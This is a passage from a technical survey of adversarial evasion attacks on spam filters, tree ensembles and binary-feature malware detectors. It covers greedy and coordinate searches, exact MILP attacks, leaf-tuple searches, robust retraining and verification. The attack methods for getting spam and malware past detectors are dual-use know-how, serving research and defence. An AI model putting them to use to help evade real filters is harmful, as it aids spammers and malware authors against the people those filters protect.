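| Change | Points removed | Cost | Points per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |

A greedy attacker starts with A, which removes the most points per unit of cost, and is then one point short. Adding B or C brings the total cost to 6.5. B and C together would cost only 5, which is the optimum. If the attacker could make part of a change, the greedy order would be right, because A and one fifth of B would remove 10 points at a cost of 4.5.

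A local search can also get stuck at the greedy answer, A and B. Undoing either change leaves the email blocked, and so does replacing both with C, the kind of move that Lowd and Meek's search allows. Replacing only A with C reaches the optimum, but their search doesn't include one-for-one swaps because these save nothing when all changes cost the same. If A cost 400 instead of 4, their search could still stop at A and B, for a total cost of 402.5. Li and Vorobeychik describe the factor-of-two guarantee as covering weighted costs, but Lowd and Meek's theorem covers only equal costs.

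Li and Vorobeychik note that a spammer can often replace a suspicious word with a synonym or a slight misspelling and lose very little, so they grouped interchangeable words and changed the cost function to allow for substitution within a group. On a collection of Enron emails, they formed groups by allowing substitutions of up to two, three or four letters. The error rates of four kinds of classifier rose sharply, and the attack grew stronger as the groups grew larger. A substitution flips two features, since one word disappears and another appears, so a search that flips one feature at a time may reject the first flip of a useful substitution.

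### Coordinate greedy

Li and Vorobeychik wanted a search that would work on any classifier and with any cost. Their attacker, unlike Lowd and Meek's, can see the classifier's score f, which is positive for spam and negative for legitimate email, and minimises the sum of score and cost, Q(x′) = f(x′) + c(x′, x). A spammer benefits from a lower score only if the email gets past the filter, so the true objective replaces f(x′) with the smaller of f(x′) and zero. Li and Vorobeychik prove that, whenever some evasion is worth its cost, an attacker who finds the global minimum of Q has an email that evades the filter and is also optimal under the true objective.

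The search itself, coordinate greedy, works as follows.

1. Start from the original email and pick a feature at random.
2. Flip it, and keep the change if Q falls.
3. Pick another feature at random, and continue until Q has stopped improving.
4. If the score is still zero or higher, discard all the changes and return the original email.

If a feature has more than two values, the search tries them all and keeps the best, as *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes. The last step reflects the attacker's interests, since altering an email takes effort that is wasted if the filter still blocks it.

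Li and Vorobeychik stop the search when the ratio between the logarithms of Q before and after a step reaches a set tolerance. But when the search picks features at random, a single step without progress is weak evidence of a local optimum. If only one of 2,000 possible flips would still help, a random pick misses it 1,999 times in 2,000. With binary features, the attacker can be sure of having reached a local optimum only after trying every flip from the same point.

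Coordinate greedy uses only the value of Q, so it works on almost any classifier, even one whose score has no gradient or that can't be written as a formula. However, it requires many evaluations. With 2,000 words, a search that picks words at random needs about 16,000 flips on average to try every word at least once, whereas one backward pass through a neural network gives the slope for all of them.

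### Two words that help only together

Single flips fail when words interact. Take a filter with the score

f = 1 + x₁ + x₂ − 4x₁x₂

and let each change cost 0.3. The original email contains neither word.

| Words added | Score | Cost | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Second only | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Each word looks suspicious by itself, so coordinate greedy rejects it and returns the original email. Adding both words would get the email through.

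Random restarts help here, as they do for PGD. A random start is equally likely to be any of the four combinations. A start with both words is already optimal, and the search stays stuck at a start with neither. From a start with one word, the outcome depends on which feature the search picks first. If it picks the missing word, it adds that word and succeeds. If it picks the word that is present, it removes that word, because this also lowers Q, and ends up at the original email. A restart therefore succeeds with probability ¼ + ½ × ½ = ½, and five restarts all fail with probability 1/32.

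Some of these failures happen because the search chooses a feature at random. A search that tried both flips and took the better one would succeed from either one-word email, so it would fail only when it started with neither word. Each restart would succeed with probability ¾, and the chance of five restarts all failing would be less than 1 in 1,000.

### How many restarts are enough

Because the number of possible emails is finite, local search with enough random restarts will eventually find the global optimum, since one of the restarts will eventually begin there. Random guessing has the same guarantee, but either method could take many tries, since even 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion different emails.

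How many restarts coordinate greedy needs depends on the size of the optimum's basin. Li and Vorobeychik define p_L as the probability that coordinate greedy with L restarts misses the optimum, and they measured how quickly it falls as L grows. They found that relatively few restarts are needed and call the convergence "remarkably fast". *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* reports the same result for several learning algorithms, with both discrete and continuous features.

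These experiments show that traps were uncommon or easy to escape in the classifiers tested, but the results don't carry over to every classifier. Estimating p_L also requires knowing the optimum, which exhaustive search can find only when there are few features. With more features, a researcher can compare each result with the best one from many restarts, but if every restart got trapped, the comparison would not reveal it.

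Such a trap is easy to construct by extending the two-word example to k words. Let each word raise the score by one point unless all k are present, in which case the score drops to −1. Let the changes be cheap enough for the full set to be worth its cost. A restart now succeeds if it begins with all k words, or if it begins with all but one and picks the missing word first. From any email that lacks two or more, adding one of them raises Q, so the search removes words instead. The chance of success works out at

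2 / 2ᵏ

which is ½ for two words, as before, but 1 in 512 for ten and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty. To make the chance of total failure as small as 1/32, the attacker needs five restarts with two words, nearly 1,800 with ten and about 1.8 million with twenty.

Nobody designs a filter like this on purpose, and a word that is harmful in every combination but one would be unusual in real email. But the example shows why a few restarts can be enough for one classifier and useless for another with no more features. The number of restarts needed depends on how many changes must be made together before any of them helps.

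### When each change helps less than the last

The opposite pattern makes local search easier. Suppose two edits to an email each weaken the same suspicious phrase, so the second edit achieves less once the attacker has made the first. If every change behaves like this, the attacker's objective is submodular. Formally, let g(S) be the gain from making the set of changes S. Then g is submodular if, for any change a and any sets S and T with S contained in T,

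g(S with a) − g(S) ≥ g(T with a) − g(T)

An attacker limited to K changes can choose them greedily, trying every remaining change in each round and keeping the one with the largest gain. (Coordinate greedy instead picks a feature at random and accepts any improvement.) If g is submodular and extra changes never reduce it, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

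The guarantee follows from how quickly the shortfall shrinks, where the shortfall is the difference between the best possible gain from K changes and the gain so far. Adding all K changes of the best set would close the shortfall. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the shortfall, so one of them must close at least 1/K of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After K rounds, the remaining shortfall is at most (1 − 1/K)ᴷ of the original, which is below 1/e. The guaranteed share of the best gain is 75% for two changes and 65% for ten, and it approaches 63% as K grows.

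For example, suppose changes B and C each remove 4 points of suspicion from different parts of an email. Change A removes 4.1 points, but B would also remove 2 of these and C another 2. With two changes allowed, a greedy attack picks A first and then gains only 2 more points from B or C, for a total of 6.1. The best pair, B and C, removes 8. The greedy attack therefore achieves 76% of the best gain, just above the guaranteed 75%. This guarantee limits the loss in the objective but does not ensure evasion. If the filter lets an email through after a drop of 7 points, the greedy attack fails, while B and C together would succeed.

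Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, applied this theory to neural text classifiers. They prove that the attack objective is submodular for some popular kinds of network under a simplifying assumption, which gives a greedy attacker the 1 − 1/e guarantee. Their attack paraphrases both single words and whole sentences to preserve their meaning. They report that, on three text-classification tasks, it was more successful and more efficient than earlier attacks, and they had people judge the quality and coherence of the altered texts.

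The attack's success in practice is better established than its guarantee. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* objects to an earlier greedy attack on text classifiers, apparently that of Lei and colleagues, because its proof requires the network's weights to be positive. Positive weights help because, if each unit's response also flattens out as its input grows, a second useful change can't achieve more than it would have alone. But developers do not normally impose this restriction, which can make networks less accurate, so the guarantee may not cover the networks people use.

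### Guarantees for less regular classifiers

*Attackability Characterization* therefore uses a weaker condition. The submodularity ratio γ compares the sum of the gains from several changes made separately with the gain from making them all together, in the worst case over all starting sets. It is 1 or more for a submodular objective and smaller when changes reinforce one another. Greedy choice then achieves at least

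1 − e^(−γ)

of the best gain. This gives the familiar 63% when γ is 1, but only 39% when γ is 0.5 and 18% when it is 0.2.

In the two-word trap, neither word lowers the score by itself, so the separate gains sum to 0, but both words together lower the score by 2. The ratio is therefore 0, which leaves no guarantee. This is the right result, because a search that tests one change at a time finds no first change that lowers the score.

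The paper derives a lower limit on γ from two bounds on the curvature of the classifier's score. M limits how sharply the attack objective may bend downwards, and m is negative if the objective may also bend upwards. If m is positive, the objective always bends downwards and γ is at least m/M. If m is negative, the limit falls with the square of the number of changes. For example, with M = 1, m = −0.1 and a gradient of length 1, the formula guarantees 38% of the best gain for a single change but only 8% for ten.

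These are worst-case limits, and greedy attacks may do much better. They measure how close a greedy attack is guaranteed to come to the best attack, not how much damage the best attack does, although the paper presents them as a measure of how "attackable" a classifier is. A classifier could have a very smooth score and still be robust, in which case a greedy search would reliably come close to the best attack, but that attack would do little damage.

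Greedy choice also takes a lot of computation, because the paper defines the gain from a set of changes as the best result from any subset. This definition ensures that allowing an extra change never makes the attacker worse off. But once the search has chosen ten changes, it has to consider about 1,000 combinations of them for each new candidate. The paper proposes a faster version that uses the gradient to estimate which candidates are worth trying. It leaves the problem of keeping altered text readable to later work, though Lei and colleagues had already addressed it with paraphrases.

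### Retraining on the examples that the search finds

A defender can use the same search to improve a filter. Li and Vorobeychik's method, RAD, first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then runs the attack on every spam email in the training data, adds any new altered emails to the data with the label "spam", and trains again. It repeats this until the attack produces no new emails, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments.

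RAD is similar to adversarial training of image networks, but it keeps every example it has added, and its guarantee depends on this. When RAD stops, the training data already contain every email that the attack would produce against the final classifier. The training loss includes the loss on those emails plus other terms that can't be negative, so it is at least as large as the loss the attacker could cause on the training emails. A defender who makes the training loss small therefore also limits the damage. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender removes old examples or gives them less weight to keep spam and legitimate email in balance.

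*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* compared RAD with SMA, a related method that writes the defender's problem as a mixed-integer linear program. On Enron emails with 30 binary features, RAD did nearly as well as SMA and took far less time. SMA could handle only 15 to 30 features, while RAD scaled to thousands. Retraining did not make the classifiers significantly worse at sorting ordinary email.

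The close agreement with SMA doesn't rule out failures caused by interacting words, because SMA works only with linear classifiers, where one word's effect on the score doesn't depend on the others. The comparison may also not be fully independent. SMA has to generate attacks as it runs, and Li and Vorobeychik suggest doing this for the objective Q with coordinate greedy, the search that RAD uses.

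### What a weak search does to retraining

Li and Vorobeychik say that RAD's guarantee fails if a real attacker can compute a better evasion than the defender does. In the two-word trap, coordinate greedy without restarts returns the original email, which is already in the training data. RAD therefore adds nothing and stops with a classifier that seems secure, although adding two words still gets the spam through. With five restarts, the defender finds the evasion 31 times in 32 and can train against it.

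To allow for an imperfect search, Li and Vorobeychik add a correction that depends on p_L. With 1,000 spam emails and a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, the defender must allow for about 19 errors beyond the training loss if the search misses the optimum 1% of the time. If it misses half the time, the allowance grows to about 556 errors, more than half the emails, and the guarantee is of little use.

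A weak search can also make one kind of classifier look safer than another. In the 2016 experiments on Enron emails, this time with word frequencies as features, an ordinary neural network was much harder to evade than linear classifiers. The difference could be real, or the search may have stopped at a local optimum on the network, whereas it is certain to find the optimum for a linear classifier with continuous features. The same paper's pictures of altered digits suggest the opposite, since the attack had to change a digit much more to fool a linear classifier than to fool a network.

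Human attackers may be weaker still. The 2016 paper also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. They did much worse than the automated search, and the paper concludes that such searches probably overestimate the risk in many settings. This is reassuring only about attackers who edit emails by hand, since spammers can also run search programs.

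Retraining also changes the classifier being searched. RAD stops when the search finds nothing new, either because few evasions remain or because the remaining ones have become hard to find. Single-step training made evasions harder to find on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. A value of p_L measured on an ordinary classifier may therefore be too low for a retrained one, and a defender who tests the retrained classifier with the same search and number of restarts would not notice.

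## Decision-tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The results lead to a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, often hundreds, and the total determines the class. Random forests train their trees independently on random parts of the data, while boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Most of the experiments below use XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees.

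The thresholds in a decision-tree ensemble divide the feature space into boxes. A change that crosses no threshold leaves the input at the same leaf in every tree, so the score is constant within each box. The gradient is zero inside the boxes and does not exist at their edges. PGD therefore has no useful gradient to follow, even when the features are continuous.

An example ensemble has two trees and two features, p and q. The first tree compares both features with 0.5, and the second compares p with 0.3.

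| Tree | Leaf | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | p < 0.5 and q < 0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | B | p < 0.5 and q ≥ 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | C | p ≥ 0.5 and q < 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | D | p ≥ 0.5 and q ≥ 0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | E | p < 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | F | p ≥ 0.3 | 1 |

The original input, p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, reaches leaves A and E and scores 1. The classifier errs if the score falls below zero. Raising p to 0.3 sends the input to A and F, which lowers the score to −1. This change is allowed with ε = 0.125, but PGD started at the original input doesn't find it. Every slope there is zero, so the sign of every slope is also zero and the search never moves. On trees, PGD with random starts therefore amounts to random guessing, and here a start succeeds only if it lands at p ≥ 0.3, which is a tenth of the ball.

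### A zero gradient is not a defence

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a proposed defence for network intrusion detection systems, adds two kinds of boosted trees to its classifiers, partly because gradient-based attack directions against such trees are "largely uninformative". This is true, but adding the trees protects only against attackers who rely on gradients.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked XGBoost with two black-box methods in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. The first, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring the change in loss, which is usually zero if the input stays in the same box. The second, the Square Attack, is the random search that AutoAttack also uses. The table gives average accuracy as ε rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature.

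| Data | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing web addresses | 98.1% | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 97.4% | 88.6% | 29.9% |

A tester who used only ZOO would wrongly conclude that the phishing classifier was almost perfectly robust. In a separate test on the phishing data, increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 did not change the result. ZOO also had more evaluations than the Square Attack in the main comparison, with 980 per phishing example at each ε against 150.

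These figures come from single runs on 300 test examples. The phishing features take only two or three values, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations generally produces a value that no real web address has. The experiment shows that the model is fragile, but not that a phisher could exploit it this way.

The direction of a perturbation matters for tree ensembles too, although the attacker has to find it without a gradient. Random noise can fool a tree because the tree's score jumps at every threshold, but an optimised attack can do so more often. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two at the same maximum size on two collections of network traffic. On one of them, N-BaIoT, the attack evaded XGBoost 64.7% of the time at ε = 0.5, and noise did so 26.1% of the time. The difference was largest at ε = 0.1, at 52 percentage points. The altered inputs may not correspond to real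 traffic.

### The exact attack

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, gave the first exact attack on tree ensembles. They also proved that finding the smallest change that evades an ensemble is NP-hard, by reducing the satisfiability problem to it with one small tree for each logical condition.

Their attack is a mixed-integer linear program, like the one Tjeng and colleagues later used for ReLU networks, but its switches represent splits and leaves. In the two-tree example, three split variables are enough:

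s₁ = 1 if p < 0.5, s₂ = 1 if q < 0.5, s₃ = 1 if p < 0.3

Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. For leaf A, the constraints are

a ≤ s₁

a ≤ s₂

a ≥ s₁ + s₂ − 1

so a is 1 exactly when both conditions hold. Other constraints tie the split variables to the feature values, which rules out contradictions such as p being below 0.3 but not below 0.5. The last requirement is that the classifier errs:

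−2a + 2b + 2c − 2d + 3e + f < 0

The solver then minimises the distance from the original input. Here it sets s₁ and s₂ to 1 and s₃ to 0, and returns p = 0.3 with q unchanged.

The program's size grows in proportion to the number of leaves. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with four levels of tests needs at most 16,000 leaf variables and 15,000 split variables. Solving time is less predictable, and Kantchelian and colleagues report times from a few seconds to 30 minutes per input in an early version of the paper.

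### One feature at a time

Their faster attack is a coordinate descent. In each round it compares all the features, unlike coordinate greedy, and changes the one that moves the score furthest towards an error. It repeats this until it has used up its budget.

Kantchelian and colleagues' method, symbolic prediction, finds the effect of every single-feature change in one pass over the trees. This avoids rerunning the whole ensemble for each feature, which would be slow. A feature can affect a tree's output only if the tree tests it on the path that the input takes, so the attack follows each path once. Where changing the tested feature would reverse the test's result, the attack follows both branches and records the difference between the two predictions.

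In the example, the input passes three tests. Raising q to 0.5 would move it from leaf A to leaf B and add 4 to the score. Raising p to between 0.3 and 0.5 would move it from E to F and subtract 2. Raising p to 0.5 or more would also move it from A to C, for a net gain of 2. The attack picks the second change and succeeds at once.

For T trees of depth J and n features, the early version puts the work per round at about TJ² + n operations, compared with nTJ for the simple method. With 1,000 trees of depth 4 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the simple method needs nearly 190 times as many operations. The attack took less than a second per image.

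### Fragile trees and what hardening did

Kantchelian and colleagues ran both attacks on classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained the classifiers on 11,876 MNIST images and measured robustness on 100 test images that every model classified correctly. Boosted trees were among the most accurate models, yet the exact attack typically had to change only eight of the 784 pixels to fool them. Boosted trees and random forests were the least robust models under all four distance measures.

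The solver also found exact minimum distances for the linear models and one shallow network, so the comparison is fair to them. For the deeper neural network and a Gaussian-kernel classifier, the researchers had only heuristic attacks, which may overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Trees may therefore be less unusual than the ranking suggests.

The fast attack was mainly a tool for hardening the trees. In the early version, the researchers attacked all the training images with a budget of ten pixels, added the results to the training data, and retrained. After 60 rounds, the exact minimum number of pixels an attack had to change had typically risen from eight to 30, and accuracy on ordinary images had improved slightly. The final version attacks the current model before adding each new tree, with a budget of 28 pixels. The resulting ensemble was so hard to analyse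 that the solver had not finished after a day, and the distances for that model are only the smallest it could find in an hour.

Both hardened models became easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels. Hardening them against an attack that limits how many pixels change, but not how much each one changes, had not prepared them for this.

Kantchelian and colleagues do not report how much farther the fast attack's examples are from the original input than the exact attack's, and they measured speed and distance on only one small task. A direct comparison is available in later work, but for a different local search.

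### Moving from leaf to leaf

In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) search over combinations of leaves instead of feature values. They describe an input by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. In the example, the original input's tuple is (A, E). Every input with the same tuple gets the same score, so the search needs to consider each tuple only once, at the point in its box nearest to the original input.

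The attack starts from an input that already fools the classifier and moves back towards the original. At each step it considers the leaf tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, keeps those that are possible and still fool the classifier, and moves to the one nearest the original. It stops when no such move brings it closer.

Suppose the search starts at (D, F). The nearest point of that box has p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, so the largest change to a feature is 0.3. Lowering p alone leads to (B, F), and lowering q alone leads to (C, F). Both score 3, so a search that changes one feature at a time is stuck. But replacing leaf D with leaf A gives (A, F), which still scores −1. Its nearest point has p = 0.3 and q = 0.3, so the largest change is now 0.1, which is the global optimum.

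Reaching a leaf deep in a tree may require changing several features at once. A single leaf swap can do this while the other trees' contributions to the score stay fixed, so the attack can update the score by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new one's. It can also ignore most trees, because a swap can bring the input closer only in a tree whose thresholds currently stop the input from moving closer. On MNIST, each step considered about 368 tuples, which took about as much computation as running the model once.

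Zhang and colleagues compared this neighbourhood with two simpler ones on ordinary boosted trees. The table shows the average L2 (straight-line) distance from the original. A smaller distance is better for the attacker.

| Allowed move | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | HIGGS | Time per MNIST image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature across its nearest threshold | 0.229 | 0.181 | 0.011 | 0.07 s |
| One leaf, all other trees unchanged | 0.108 | 0.096 | 0.009 | 0.11 s |
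| One leaf, other trees free to change | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 2.37 s |

HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 features. Letting the other trees change gives a larger neighbourhood and better results, but each candidate then requires rerunning the whole ensemble.

When the search stops, single swaps to some leaves may still bring the input closer to the original, but no combination of those leaves gives a nearer adversarial example. Single-word changes in a text filter lack this guarantee. It holds for tree ensembles because the score is a sum over trees. If several swaps together kept the input misclassified, the least harmful of them would have done so alone, and the search would have made that swap.

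The guarantee doesn't cover leaves that the input can reach only if two or more trees change together. Such leaves are common in large ensembles. On HIGGS, the search typically ended with 23 of the 300 trees at different leaves from those of the true optimum, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that moves of about eight trees at a time would have reached the optimum. To escape some of these local optima, the full attack uses 20 random starting points and randomly alters some features whenever the search stalls.

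### Speed and distance against the exact solver

Zhang and colleagues ran both the full attack and the solver from Kantchelian and colleagues on the same boosted trees. Each distance below is the largest change to any one feature (L-infinity), with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and training | Leaf-tuple distance | True minimum | Leaf-tuple time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
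| MNIST 2s and 6s, ordinary | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.22 s | 29 s |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.24 s | 375 s |
| MNIST, robust | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.23 s | 20 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.37 s | 15 min |
| HIGGS, ordinary | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 52 min |

The attack's distance was about twice the true minimum on the ordinary MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models, but only 7% above it on the robustly trained MNIST model. These ratios are approximate because the solver was so slow on the larger models that its averages cover fewer examples than the attack's.

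On the ordinary MNIST model, a random search that moves a few features to the edge of the ball ended at four times the minimum distance, and two black-box attacks that use only the predicted class ended at 8 and 14 times. All three took longer than the leaf-tuple attack and did worse. The leaf-tuple attack did better on random forests, coming within 7% of the minimum L2 distance on all nine datasets.

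*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) speeds up attacks when an attacker or tester must process thousands of inputs. On MNIST and a web-spam dataset, fewer than a tenth of the features were changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. The method therefore identifies the commonly changed features from the first few attacks, holds the rest fixed, and removes every branch that the input can no longer reach. When this smaller problem has no solution, the full problem may still have one, so the safer version of the method then runs the full search. These shortcuts made two existing attacks, one of them the exact solver, 7.7 times faster on average.

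### Proving that no evasion exists

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that for a single tree, one can find the exact smallest evasion in time proportional to the size of the tree, by checking how far each leaf's box is from the input. For an ensemble, the method uses a graph whose vertices are the leaves, with an edge between two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a region. Choosing one leaf from each tree therefore gives a possible leaf tuple if the chosen leaves are all connected to each other. Finding the worst such tuple is still hard, but the method can merge trees a few at a time and stop early with a distance within which no adversarial example exists.

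Such a lower bound can be closer to the true minimum than an attack's result is. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the ordinary MNIST model, the bound averaged 0.011, compared with 0.014 for the true minimum and 0.029 for the leaf-tuple attack. On HIGGS the attack was closer, matching the solver's 0.004, while the bound was 0.002.

Developers can also build ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature lie far apart. If no permitted change to a feature can reach thresholds in two trees, the attacker's best change against one tree doesn't interfere with the best change against another. Under an L-infinity limit, the verifier can then find the worst reachable leaf of each tree separately and add up their values, much as an attacker on a linear classifier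 can choose the change to each feature separately.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the method from trees that vote to boosted trees, and allows exact verification in polynomial time for L-infinity limits. It was up to 100 times faster than existing verifiers on standard boosted ensembles. The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat, though the 2023 paper describes the loss as limited. The method does not help with the many ordinary ensembles already in use.

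## Malware described by yes-or-no attributes

A neural network that detects malware has gradients, unlike a decision tree, but an attacker can't follow them in small steps when every feature is 0 or 1. A separate tool produces these features by checking the program for a fixed list of attributes, such as the permissions a phone app requests or the functions a Windows program imports from the operating system. It records a 1 for each attribute the program has and a 0 for each it lacks, and the network receives only these values. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes these long binary vectors as the dominant representation in Android malware detection.

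Nearly all the entries are zero. DREBIN is a widely used collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It covers 545,333 attributes, but the average app has only 48 of them. More than half of the attributes are network addresses, most of which appear in few apps.

### Attackers who may only add

Removing an attribute can break a program, while adding an unused one usually does no harm. Many studies therefore let the attacker turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. The feasible set is then

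S(x) = all binary vectors x′ with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every attribute i

If attributes can be added but not removed, a program with the vector (1, 0, 0) has four permitted versions, which are (1, 0, 0) itself, (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). A program that lacks n attributes has 2ⁿ permitted versions. For the average malicious DREBIN app, which has 62 attributes, that number is more than 160,000 digits long. The rule is a simplification, because a program changed to match a permitted vector may not still run.

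In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked networks they had trained on DREBIN. Their search computes the slope of the network's "benign" probability with respect to each attribute, adds the absent attribute with the largest positive slope, and repeats. It stops when the network classifies the app as benign, when no absent attribute has a positive slope, or after 20 additions. The researchers allowed only additions to the app's manifest, the file listing its components and permissions, because extra entries there don't interfere with the code.

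The attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malicious apps that a network had previously detected, depending on the network. Neither the number of layers nor their width explained the difference. The published version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), reports 63%. One attempted defence was to train the network on manifest attributes alone, which made it rely entirely on the attributes the attacker could change. This raised the attack's success rate to as much as 99%.

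This search never checks whether an addition raised the benign probability. It uses the slope, which describes the effect of a tiny change, to predict the effect of changing an attribute from 0 to 1.

### Why projected gradient descent transfers badly

Suppose a detector looks at two attributes, computes the score

(x₁ + x₂ − 1)²

and flags a program if the score is 0.5 or more. A program with neither attribute scores 1. Both slopes there are −2, so PGD, treating the attributes as numbers between 0 and 1, raises them together until it reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0. But no program has half an attribute. Rounding both values up gives (1, 1) and rounding both down gives (0, 0), and the detector flags both because they score 1. Adding either attribute alone would have given a score of 0.

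The attack didn't fail because of a local optimum. The score is convex, and (0.5, 0.5) is a global minimum over all fractional vectors.

Random rounding works better here. If each 0.5 becomes 1 with probability ½, the result has exactly one attribute half the time, so the chance that five attempts all fail is 1 in 32. A random starting point also helps because it breaks the tie between the two values. With more attributes, each change can be so small that ordinary rounding removes it. If the score is (x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 1)², PGD from the original program stops with each attribute at 0.1. Rounding then returns the original program, although adding any one of the ten attributes would evade the detector.

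The gradient also depends on how the network behaves between 0 and 1, where there are no programs and no training data. For example, x and x² are equal at both 0 and 1, but at 0 the slope of x is 1 and the slope of x² is 0.

### Four attacks on Windows programs

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of adapting gradient attacks to binary features. The researchers collected 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign Windows programs and recorded which of 22,761 system functions each one imported. They used 19,000 programs of each kind for training and testing. The detector was a network with three hidden layers of 300 units. Attackers could only add functions, with no overall limit on how many.

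Two of the attacks take 50 sign-based steps of 0.02 through fractional values, then round at either a fixed threshold or a random one for each attribute. The other two stay on binary vectors. At each step, bit gradient ascent adds every attribute whose slope is at least the root-mean-square slope across all attributes, while bit coordinate ascent changes only the attribute whose slope indicates the largest increase in loss. All four return the original program if their result has a lower loss than the original.

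The researchers also trained a network against each attack. The table gives the percentage of malicious test programs that five of the networks missed.

| Training | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Bit gradient | Bit coordinate | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
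| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Bit gradient | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| Bit coordinate | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

Rounding did not visibly weaken the attack on the ordinary network. Fifty steps of 0.02 add up to 1, so an attribute whose slope stays positive reaches 1 without rounding. There was also no limit on how many attributes the attacker could add. Rounding matters when the search ends on fractions, either because a slope changes sign or because the attack is designed to keep its changes small.

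Bit coordinate ascent did much worse than Grosse and colleagues' attack, which also adds one attribute at a time. This is possibly because the method, as published, ranks all possible changes, including forbidden removals, and then restores any attribute it has removed. If a removal ranks first, the vector stays the same, so the next step picks the same removal and the search gets stuck. Grosse and colleagues avoid this by ranking only the additions.

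Training with random rounding gave the best protection. It exposed the network to about four times as many different malicious vectors as ordinary training did, because random rounding can turn the same program into a different vector each time. But the 35% in the last column was a sign that the attack used in training had missed many evasions.

### Using slopes to choose which flips to try

A better approach uses the gradient to suggest flips and the detector itself to judge them. For attribute j, the estimated change in the score f is

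(1 − 2xⱼ) × ∂f/∂xⱼ

The factor 1 − 2xⱼ is the change a flip makes to xⱼ, which is 1 if the attribute is absent and −1 if it is present. The attacker shortlists the permitted flips with the best estimates, runs the detector on each, and keeps the one that works best.

For example, suppose a program has the vector (0, 0, 1), its score is

−1 − 3x₁ + 4x₁² − x₂ + 2x₃

and the detector flags scores of 0.5 or more. The program scores 1.

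| Flip | Slope | Estimated change | True change | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the first attribute | −3 | −3 | +1 | Yes |
| Add the second attribute | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Remove the third attribute | 2 | −2 | −2 | No |

An attacker who chooses by slope alone adds the first attribute, which makes the program look more suspicious. Testing both attributes on a shortlist of two before choosing leads the attacker to add the second instead, which brings the score to 0.

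The estimates are exact for single flips if the score is linear in each attribute separately. Otherwise they can be wrong in size or sign, as here. Testing a shortlist corrects these errors with little computation. With 22,761 attributes and a shortlist of 20, each round takes one backward pass and 20 evaluations of the detector, whereas trying every flip could take more than 22,000 evaluations. But a shortlist of single flips does not help if two flips work only when made together, and it can leave out a good flip whose slope is small.

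### Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search

In the robust malware detection challenge, attackers and defenders competed on the same 22,761 Windows functions, and each side prepared its entry without seeing the other's. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest and the winning method, GRAMS. Two of the paper's authors organised the challenge, and the other four entered GRAMS.

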